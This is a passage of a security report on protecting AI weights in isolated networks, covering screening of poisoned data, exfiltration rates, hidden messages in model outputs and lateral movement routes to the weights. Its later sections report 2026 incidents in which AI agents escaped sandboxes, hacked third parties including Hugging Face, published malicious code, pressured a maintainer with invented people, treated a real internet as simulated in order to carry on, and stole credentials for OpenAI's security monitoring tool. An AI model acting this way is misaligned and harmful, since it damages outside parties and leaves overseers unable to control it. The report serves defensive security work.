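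Isolation may even make a model's hidden behaviour harder to find. Millions of people use a public model, and some of them may notice odd behaviour and report it. An isolated model has far fewer users, and outside researchers cannot examine it. The best time to look is before the weights go in, when more people can run tests. Those tests can reveal a hidden behaviour, but they can't rule out one whose trigger nobody thought to try.

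*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security, predicts that data poisoning will become more likely as AI systems become more valuable targets. This matters most for a store that keeps training its models, because each new batch of data gives an attacker another opportunity.

### What staging and screening can catch

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like hardware, as a possible carrier of attacks from further up the supply chain. Everything from outside first arrives in a staging area, where automatic detectors look for poisoned training data, text designed to make a model ignore its rules, and inputs altered to mislead it. The detectors check text, images, sound, video and code, and apply stricter thresholds to riskier material such as training data. Data that fails stays in quarantine.

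A staging area is useful even with mediocre detectors. Staff can open a hostile file there without exposing the internal systems, and nothing gets in unchecked. Screening should catch known malicious programs and text that closely resembles earlier attacks. It will do worse with a poisoned example that looks harmless by itself and works only when combined with many others.

Attackers can also target the detectors. Code from outside might contain text written to fool an AI code reviewer into approving it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They require companies to invest in detection research, but list whether detection will ever be good enough as an open question.

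People cannot read all the training data themselves. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. If that were all plain text, at about six bytes per word, one person reading 250 words a minute day and night would need more than 12,000 years to read it. Under the detailed rules of the SL5 draft, reviewers therefore check all or a sample of what the detectors flagged or could not decide on. A poisoned document that the detectors pass may reach the model without a human reading it.

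The draft also has companies record which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so they can screen it again when detectors improve. This works well for data that hasn't been used yet. But if a company has already trained a model on the data and finds the poison years later, it learns only that the model is suspect. It would then have to retrain the model or work out what the model had learned.

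### How long a file takes to leave

On the way out, the defender can rely on arithmetic. The time a file needs to cross a connection is its size divided by the bandwidth, the amount of data that the connection carries per second. Engineers measure file sizes in bytes and bandwidth in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so a 70-gigabyte model comes to 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits:

5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 1.12 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 3.5 years

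5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 560 seconds, or about 9 minutes

The slower rate, 5 kilobits per second, is less than a tenth of the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. The faster one, 1 gigabit per second, is the speed of an ordinary office connection.

| What leaves | Size | At 5 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
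| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | 0.0003 seconds | Under a millionth of a second |
| Ten pages of notes on a training method | 30 kilobytes | 48 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| A model with 70 billion parameters, half a byte each | 35 gigabytes | 1.8 years | 3.2 days | 4.7 minutes |
| The same model, one byte each | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 9.3 minutes |
| A model with a trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 101 years | 185 days | 4.4 hours |

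The SL5 draft calls for a hardware limit on outgoing data for this reason. A few years of protection may be enough, since a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones exist.

RAND suggests that at Security Level 4, the data leaving the protected area in a year should total no more than a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 percent. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to steal. But a thief may not need a full copy. Models often work well with their parameters rounded to half a byte each. If the original file uses two bytes per parameter, rounding cuts it to a quarter of its size, and stealing it would take five years. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might already give a thief dangerous capabilities. If so, stealing a rounded copy of that quarter would take 15 months. RAND therefore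 advises owners to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

For a completely isolated network at Level 5, RAND proposes a fixed limit of 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving by all routes combined, including discs and paper. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months to leave, or 10 months if its parameters were rounded to half a byte each. The 70-gigabyte model would take about six weeks, so an owner who copied the limit for a model that small would get very little protection.

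Limiting outgoing data also limits how much useful work a model can deliver. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 5 percent of its size per year allows 100 gigabytes, enough for more than 500 words of plain text per second around the clock. Most organizations that used the model only in-house could work within that limit. For a 70-gigabyte model, the same percentage allows fewer than 20 words per second, shared among all its users. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarizing results before they leave the enclave, or sending out only the plan for an experiment and having a weaker model outside carry it out.

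The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that barely affected legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. Text answers fit easily under a limit, but researchers who study a model's internal workings can produce enormous amounts of data. RAND's option is to let these researchers work freely inside an isolated room but take almost nothing out.

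RAND also warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A 2-gigabyte model would take only about five weeks to copy out at 5 kilobits per second.

### Small secrets and portable drives

Limiting the data rate does almost nothing to protect small secrets. At 5 kilobits per second, a 256-bit encryption key can leave in a twentieth of a second. The key is useless without the file it unlocks, but the encrypted file may already be outside. Under the SL5 draft, couriers carry encrypted drives between enclaves, and an owner might keep an encrypted backup in another city. Someone who secretly copied one of those drives could decrypt it if the key leaked, even years later.

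The key therefore needs tighter protection than the encrypted file. The SL5 draft requires each AI chip to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the rest of the server cannot read. In RAND's version, a protected processor generates the key for the weights, and the key never leaves it. If this works as intended, an intruder who controls the server has no key to send. Isolating the key does not protect other short secrets, such as the ten pages of notes in the table or a laboratory's best idea for training models, which might fit on one page.

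Physical leakage is also mainly a threat to short secrets. All electronic equipment gives off unintended signals, such as radio waves, sound or small changes in the current it draws, which can reveal something about what it is computing. Malicious software can also produce such signals on purpose. *SPECTER* (2026), a study of one such method, assumes an attacker who already fully controls a machine on an air-gapped network and wants to extract something small, such as a key or a password. The attacker must first get the malicious software in by removable media, through a supplier or with an insider's help.

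Many experts told RAND that stealing a whole set of weights in this way was infeasible, because the signals carry so little data. Opinions on physical leakage in general varied widely, and much of what states can do is secret. The main defences are the shielding and power filters that the SL5 draft requires. RAND's Level 5 adds random noise and delays at external connections, and computations that take the same time whatever the values of the weights.

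The network limit does not apply to a drive that someone carries through the door. Someone who reaches the street in ten minutes with 70 gigabytes in a pocket has moved data at more than 900 megabits per second. Searches, supervision and careful hiring make this harder, and the choice of storage device can too. RAND would have staff export data only on media with less than a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, the limit would be 20 gigabytes, so an ordinary DVD would qualify. For the 70-gigabyte model, it would be 700 megabytes, the capacity of a CD. A thief would then need more than a hundred discs, and several people would have to approve each one.

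Old equipment is easier to overlook. RAND mentions several companies that threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. In an isolated store, a failed drive may contain the weights, so returning it to the manufacturer under warranty could leak them faster than any other route. The safe course is to destroy the drive on site and pay for a new one.

### Tolerating a small leak

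Blocking every physical signal is very expensive, so MIRI's proposal for a treaty on AI would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second. Foreign inspectors would monitor the cables of a country's data centre to check that it runs only the models the country has declared. If the country smuggled data past the monitors at 5 kilobits per second, it would need more than three years to move a model with 70 billion parameters, and could not usefully combine the hidden machines with others in a large training run.

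The physics favours the inspectors because every channel has a maximum rate, which the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives as:

*C* = *B* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power. Metal enclosures weaken the escaping signal, and deliberate jamming raises the noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal power below about 0.7 millionths of the noise power. MIRI combines enclosures and jamming with surprise inspections and sensors that detect unexpected signals. It estimates that the materials for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, not counting guards and inspections.

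These figures are preliminary. The proposal came out of a three-week research sprint, and MIRI expects that countries would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it first. But the proposal identifies a practical difficulty with the heavier shielding in the SL5 draft. AI racks need a lot of air, power and optical cable, and every opening for them makes it harder to reach 100 decibels of shielding.

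The same tolerance may not suit a store that guards a secret, because MIRI assumed an opponent who loses everything if inspectors catch a single violation. A foreign intelligence service might accept discovery as long as it already had the weights. A low data rate also doesn't protect keys or notes, as the table shows.

MIRI applies its limit to individual racks or groups of racks, so a whole building can leak much faster. If a hundred groups each held the same 70-gigabyte model and each leaked a different hundredth of it, the 3.5 years would fall to 13 days, provided that someone could collect all the signals. A small leak is acceptable for large weights if the owner limits the total leak rate of the whole building and keeps the keys inside the chips. A laboratory that also wants to protect its research ideas has a much better reason to pay for full shielding.

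### Answers are exports too

Someone can imitate much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is usually called distillation. It still requires computing power and, in most cases, a reasonably good model to start from. The new model only approximates the original, and is likely to be weakest on subjects that the imitator's questions did not cover.

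Distillation can get around a limit on outgoing data because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A million answers of 500 words each come to about 3 gigabytes, which would take eight weeks to leave at 5 kilobits per second, but only two days at RAND's 50 gigabytes a month. The number of answers an imitator would need is uncertain, since it depends on how much of the model's ability they want to reproduce.

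OpenAI has publicly accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means training another model on their answers. An isolated store has no public service to query, so an imitator would have to collect the answers after they had left the building.

For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that a company must protect. A laboratory can do this because most of the answers can stay on the isolated network. It is harder for a model that advises hospitals or writes software for sale, because its answers are meant for other people. How much this matters depends on what the answers contain. A few thousand plans for rerouting hospital supplies would teach an imitator little about the model's other abilities, while millions of worked solutions to research problems would teach far more.

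A related attack tries to calculate the model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through the ordinary paid service. When RAND asked experts whether an attacker could extend this to a whole model, their opinions ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND's defences against both attacks include limiting how many questions each user may ask, watching for unusual patterns, and altering the answers slightly, but it considers these less reliable than its other measures. They may work better in an isolated store, where the operators know who every user is and would notice a million questions from one person.

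Answers could also carry a hidden message. If a model, or an intruder who controlled its output, could hide one bit in the choice of each word, a 500-word answer would be long enough to hold a 256-bit key. The SL5 draft recommends monitoring for hidden messages. A data limit would not reveal one, because the answer would be no longer than usual.

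## Networks believed to be cut off that were not

Limits on outgoing data work only if the owner knows every route out of the system. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute each discovered that models under test or in training had acted on the public internet in ways nobody had intended. In most of these cases, somebody had left a connection open by mistake, so the model could use it without breaking through anything.

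The networks were all sandboxes on ordinary connected equipment, with no air gap, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a physical gap fails. They are much more useful for understanding how experts come to believe that a connected network is isolated, and how long that belief can last.

### Tests that ran on the real internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own test records for anything similar. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and added a fourth on 9 September.

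All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The security company Irregular built the exercises. Irregular and Anthropic both believed that the practice machines had no internet access, and Claude's prompt included this claim, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the tests measure the models' full capabilities.

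| Model | What it reached | What it did when the systems looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, an early version | Systems belonging to third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task; Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data; it also deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
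| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where it published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems; then a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was a simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's web application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began looking. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident dated from January and was discovered in August, about seven months later. Each run had involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. When Anthropic contacted the three affected companies in July, the two it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

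Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of runs that also turned out to be online, which staff found only while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further case as severe. A company with a reliable list of its connections could have searched the runs that were online from the start.

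OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfigured environment at the same supplier, Irregular, had also let an OpenAI model onto the internet, where it broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the exercise's fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had raised its own incidents with Irregular.

The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because a model told it is offline has some reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic relied on this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much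 as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The two explanations are compatible, since closing the connection would have prevented the harm and a less reckless model would have done less harm with it open. The second is more worrying for operators of an isolated store, because a mistake in the boundary may cause harm before anyone notices it.

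### A connection left open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report*. Its boundary had no faulty setting. AISI assumed the agents would attack only a simulated network, but no technical barrier enforced this. OpenAI reported that the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

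AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs it found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

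The activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring, which was not built to watch the tests, detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it credits this partly to alert people outside the institute and admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

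The sandbox between the agents and AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI misjudged the risk of open internet access, which it had accepted with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The operators of an isolated store could make the same mistake with any exception to its rules, such as a diagnostic link that was harmless when an engineer first approved it.

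### The September training run

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and announced better sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, a model in training sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the model could still use a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

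Engineers easily overlook a resolver because they think of it as a utility. But it normally has to exchange data with outside machines to look up an outside name, so a network that offers this service is connected even if its owner has closed every other route. In this case, the route through the resolver was open. China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, adds in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026) that the model had first tried to contact a search engine directly and failed.

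Detection was far quicker than in the other cases. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the July one, but it halted its top training work for 11 days, until 1 October, and decided not to resume training that model.

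Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research organization, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend, on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

### Moving the work offline

Anthropic changed its test environments first. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It added a program that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none of these had led to an outside compromise. On 9 October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

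OpenAI did something similar for training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of web pages, and will do so until OpenAI has better safeguards. This is still not an air gap, and Constantin notes that full isolation is not yet possible because staff need some outside links to run and watch the tests.

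OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models test the new boundary by trying to get online, cross internal security lines and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens and found weaknesses, but OpenAI says they revealed no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. It fixed what it could and expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

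For that reason OpenAI also worked on stopping a model quickly. It set out its safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), if monitoring detects that a model has reached the live internet, it notifies the security team and pauses the run automatically. A central system carries out the pause, so it no longer depends on each research project having its own working off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends 35 seconds after the decision to stop it. Output also stops if the central system fails.

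The 35 seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but that time is counted only from when someone or something decides to intervene, and the September alert took up to 15 minutes to arrive.

### What a physical gap would have changed

Some security practitioners had already called for much stricter isolation. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Sidhu argues that a capable agent will keep looking for vulnerabilities that let it move to the next layer. If so, with enough time and persistence it will get past a software restriction that is merely difficult to bypass. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl considers stronger isolation part of a developer's responsibility to people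 outside the test, who never agreed to take part in it.

Both companies sell security services, so they have some interest in the advice, but events since July have supported it. Seven weeks after Alspach's article, a model used a hole in OpenAI's improved software boundary without an elaborate attack.

Physically disconnecting the networks would have prevented all the failures that came from a wrong setting, because no setting can open a path where there is no connection. Name lookups need a connection as much as web pages do. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened in environments isolated as intended. Disconnection would also have prevented the AISI agents from contacting anyone on GitHub, but AISI would have had to give up the online access it wanted.

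A complete air gap is awkward to arrange for an outside tester. Anthropic now asks testers to allow only one outside connection by default, to the Anthropic service through which they use the model. To remove that connection, Anthropic would have to give the tester a copy of the weights or bring the tester's exercises into its own building. The first option gives thieves another place where they could steal the model. The second is safer but puts the developer in charge of a test that is supposed to be independent.

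An air gap would also have left the models' behaviour unchanged. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. On an isolated network, models like these could still reach that network's own machines. The AISI agent tried to talk a maintainer into accepting bad code, a tactic that requires even less access because it can be used on anyone who reads what the model writes. On an isolated network, that person would be a colleague reviewing the model's code.

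#### The cost of working offline

The main objection to air gaps is that offline models get less realistic practice and offline tests give less realistic results. A model can learn to search and read from a stored copy of a website, but the copy cannot process an order, reject a password or change overnight. A model trained only on such copies would probably be less useful for work with live services. Developers can build imitation services for training, but these cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

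The objection is stronger for safety tests. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A test without it could make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer might then release the model to people who have internet access. Anthropic, too, has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realistic testing against the risks of internet access.

How much an owner loses by staying offline depends on what the model is for. An owner whose model only answers questions about hospital supplies loses almost nothing, since the model never needs to visit a website. A company that sells agents for booking travel or managing online accounts loses a lot, which may be one reason OpenAI describes its offline rule as temporary. But OpenAI, a leading developer with strong commercial reasons to train on live websites, apparently thinks it can manage without them for now.

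AISI will have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and it is adding detailed controls over what an agent may contact. This compromise keeps some of the realism, but it relies on the same kind of software rule that failed at OpenAI in September. It seems more suitable for a test that lasts a few days under constant staff supervision than for a store that has to stay closed for years.

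### Checking that a gap is real

To find out whether a network is isolated, an operator has to start by listing its connections, with the purpose of each and the person responsible for it. The list should include services people rarely think of as connections, such as name lookup, clock synchronization, software updates and the management processors in each server. Someone then has to walk through the building and compare the list with the cables and wireless equipment actually there.

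Two organizations that share a system should both check and sign the same inventory. Irregular and Anthropic could each assume that the other had dealt with the internet connection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A signed inventory would be useful in such documentation because outsiders could compare it with the equipment.

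The operator also needs to test which connections actually exist, because an inventory records only the intended ones. A small program inside each sandbox can keep trying to reach an outside machine that the operator owns, and sound an alarm if it succeeds. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. That check would catch a connection that was open from the start, but not one that somebody opened ten hours into a 34-hour run, so the tests should continue while the model is working.

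Each failed attempt shows only that one route is closed. On 20 September, a test that tried to load a web page would have failed, as the model's own attempt did, and the operator might have concluded that the network was sealed. The program therefore has to try every type of service on the inventory. The operator should also occasionally open a route on purpose, in an empty sandbox, to confirm that the alarm works.

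There may also be routes that nobody thought to list. To find them, Anthropic recommends letting the model look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. A person should supervise closely, the exercise should be offline and preferably inside a second sandbox, and the model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic also wants prompts to forbid internet access instead of stating that there is none, because an instruction still applies if the operator is wrong about the connection.

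Monitors should measure network traffic as well as read what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the internet as simulated. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A counter of data leaving the network is cruder than either kind of monitor, but the model's explanations cannot affect its measurements.

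When a check fails, the model should stop without waiting for a person. If the tests cover the route in question, the longest time for which it can stay open with the model running is:

time between tests + time to stop the model

If a test runs every minute and stopping takes OpenAI's 35 seconds, data could leave for up to 95 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, that is about 12 gigabytes, a sixth of the 70-gigabyte model. Over a link limited to 5 kilobits per second, it is 59 kilobytes, or about 20 pages of notes. A fast stop therefore protects weights much better when hardware also limits outgoing data.

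The stop also has to work when the checking system is broken. In September the alarm sounded and a person responded, but the shutdown failed. A safer design lets the model run only while it keeps receiving a fresh all-clear from the tests, so a crashed test program stops the model just as a failed test would. But false alarms then interrupt legitimate work. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint, but a planner using the model during a flood may not be able to wait, so the owner of an emergency service has to decide in advance who may restart the model and on what evidence.

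A true air gap makes much of this simpler, because an inspector can see whether any cable leaves the room. The outbound tests should still continue, in case a technician connects a phone or modem to a server. The alarm has to ring where the guards can hear it, because no line carries the signal outside.

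## Access from inside the isolated network

An air-gapped network can still let every machine inside it contact every other. Oracle's *Isolated Local Network*, a page of product documentation, lists two threats to such a network: an accidental "convenience" connection to another network, and a trusted administrator who installs an unsigned program. That list suits a closed room with a few administrators, but a network for AI research also contains agents that write and run their own code all day, and perhaps malicious software that arrived with an update. How much harm these agents and software can do depends on the connections between the machines inside the network.

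### From one machine to the weights

Lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised machine or account to others on the same internal network, often starts somewhere unimportant. Suppose an isolated laboratory has a machine that converts documents into training data, and a malicious document gives an attacker's program control of it. The program cannot contact the attacker, so it has to carry its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did. An AI agent that misbehaves would not even need the document, because the laboratory has already given it a machine on which to run code. From either starting point, the route to the weights might look like this:

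1. The program begins with the rights of an ordinary job. It can read that job's files and contact whatever the network lets the job contact.
2. The job sometimes needs new software, so its machine can reach an internal package server. Most other machines can reach the same server. If the program can change what the server stores, or take it over through a flaw, it can affect machines to which it has no direct connection.
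3. The server stores credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) so that it can use other services without a person logging in each time. Whoever controls the server can copy them.
4. One of those credentials belongs to an administrator of a cluster, a group of machines under common management. With it, the program can start jobs on any machine in the cluster, read the disks and create accounts for itself.
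5. The machine that holds the weights belongs to the cluster or accepts jobs from it. The program can now copy or alter the weights.

Somebody created every connection on this route for a good reason, and the program never touched the outer boundary. A saboteur would already have done the damage, while a thief would still have to get the copied file out of the building, which could take years.

Dividing the network into groups helps less than it seems to if all the groups use the same service. On a network of 1,000 machines with no internal barriers, the number of pairs that can contact each other directly is:

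1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

Splitting 1,000 machines into ten separate groups of 100 reduces the number of pairs that can connect directly from 499,500 to 49,500. But if all ten groups use the same package server, every machine is still only two steps from every other.

The SL5 draft makes the last step much harder, because its weight enclaves run only signed code and limit how fast data can leave. An intruder with administrator rights on the wider research network would still be outside the enclave. However, the enclave accepts new programs from that network, so the intruder would probably attack the systems that build and sign them. If the build machine is compromised, two honest people can approve a program that differs from the one they reviewed. An intruder who wanted a laboratory's unpublished research might not need to enter the enclave, since much of that work happens outside it.

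### Remote offices inside the gap

Thiergart and colleagues allow an air-gapped network to include remote offices, which could be in a city such as San Francisco. A researcher there could work on a machine in another state without crossing the air gap, because the office and the machine are on the same isolated network. This allows remote access from the offices but not from home.

The draft requires the same physical protection for the office as for the data centre, but every extra site gives a thief another building to try. If each site had a 1 percent chance of a successful intrusion in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one intrusion across five sites would be:

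1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9 percent

The real figures are unknown. An office in a city has more staff and visitors than a remote data centre, so it may be harder to protect. Once someone is at a terminal, the distance to the weights matters much less than what the terminal's account can do. An owner can set up office machines to store nothing and only display programs that run in the data centre. This protects against theft of a machine, but not against an intruder who uses it.

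### How OpenAI's agents used a package server

The best-documented case of access from inside ended with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 August OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a detailed *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

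The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from each other, though its network was not air-gapped. Agents often need to install software, and OpenAI did not want them to contact public software repositories directly. It instead let all the sandboxes use the same internal package server, which could fetch packages from the internet. The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that METR says is not designed to hide one user's activity from another, and many of the agents logged in with the same credential.

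#### Notes and a way out

Isolation helped start the trouble by making some tasks impossible. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet that it could not open. It tried to make the package server fetch them and failed, but left a file on the server. On 12 May an agent that lacked a different file wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and left their own. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

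On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to make it send requests to internet addresses of their choice. Some of the information they needed came from the notes. On 12 June they used the same kind of flaw to query an internal interface instead.

The agents took over the server itself on 26 June while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A flaw in how the server renewed access tokens let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that ran their commands. By late on 4 July they had overloaded the server, and it stopped working.

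#### The rebuilt server

According to the technical report, OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the token flaw and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. The summary lists the rebuild under 8 July. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet through the server again.

They also rebuilt the message board that day. The new server still accepted some requests without a credential, and agents used these to create folders whose names were messages. OpenAI had closed the flaw it knew about, but others remained. The software developer Willison (2026) points to later release notes from the server's maker, JFrog, which list eight flaws whose discovery is credited to OpenAI.

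On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked its attempt to get online from there, so it instead used the package server, a shared service that the controls did not cover.

METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run an experiment for the group. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

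#### From Hugging Face back to OpenAI

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how the test was scored. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, and posted them on the board. The next day agents used the credentials, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to begin running commands on its machines. In a second example of lateral movement, they went from a single worker process to administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part, though some refused because they considered it unethical.

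Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had recognized that an autonomous AI system was at work but did not yet know whose it was.

Meanwhile, agents had taken over the rebuilt package server on 13 July and copied the key it used to sign access tokens, which let them forge an administrator's token at any time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key, and code for using it, in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Agents also used a known flaw in the operating system to take control of a machine the server ran on.

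By that evening, agents had gained administrator access to an internal research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident lists model weights among the things the agents reached.

The evidence is stronger for the outside attack than for this last part. OpenAI and Hugging Face independently found the same stolen credentials, and METR read through the agents' messages and reasoning, although it had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI to analyse the material. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June through 13 July, so the figure of 956 secrets rests on OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings in that account.

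#### The warnings

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response still did not understand the board's significance |
| 27 June | An alert reported a scan of the internal network; responders traced it to a test that was using the server as a message board and relay | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
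| 5 July | Responders found that someone had administrator control of the server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of the server's accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

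By the end of June, people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the internet access and the scanning, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected the three. This was probably harder because an internal scan looks less alarming when it comes from a model that is supposed to be practising hacking. The delay on 19 July also did harm, because the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, while the tests were still running.

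### The same tests without the internet

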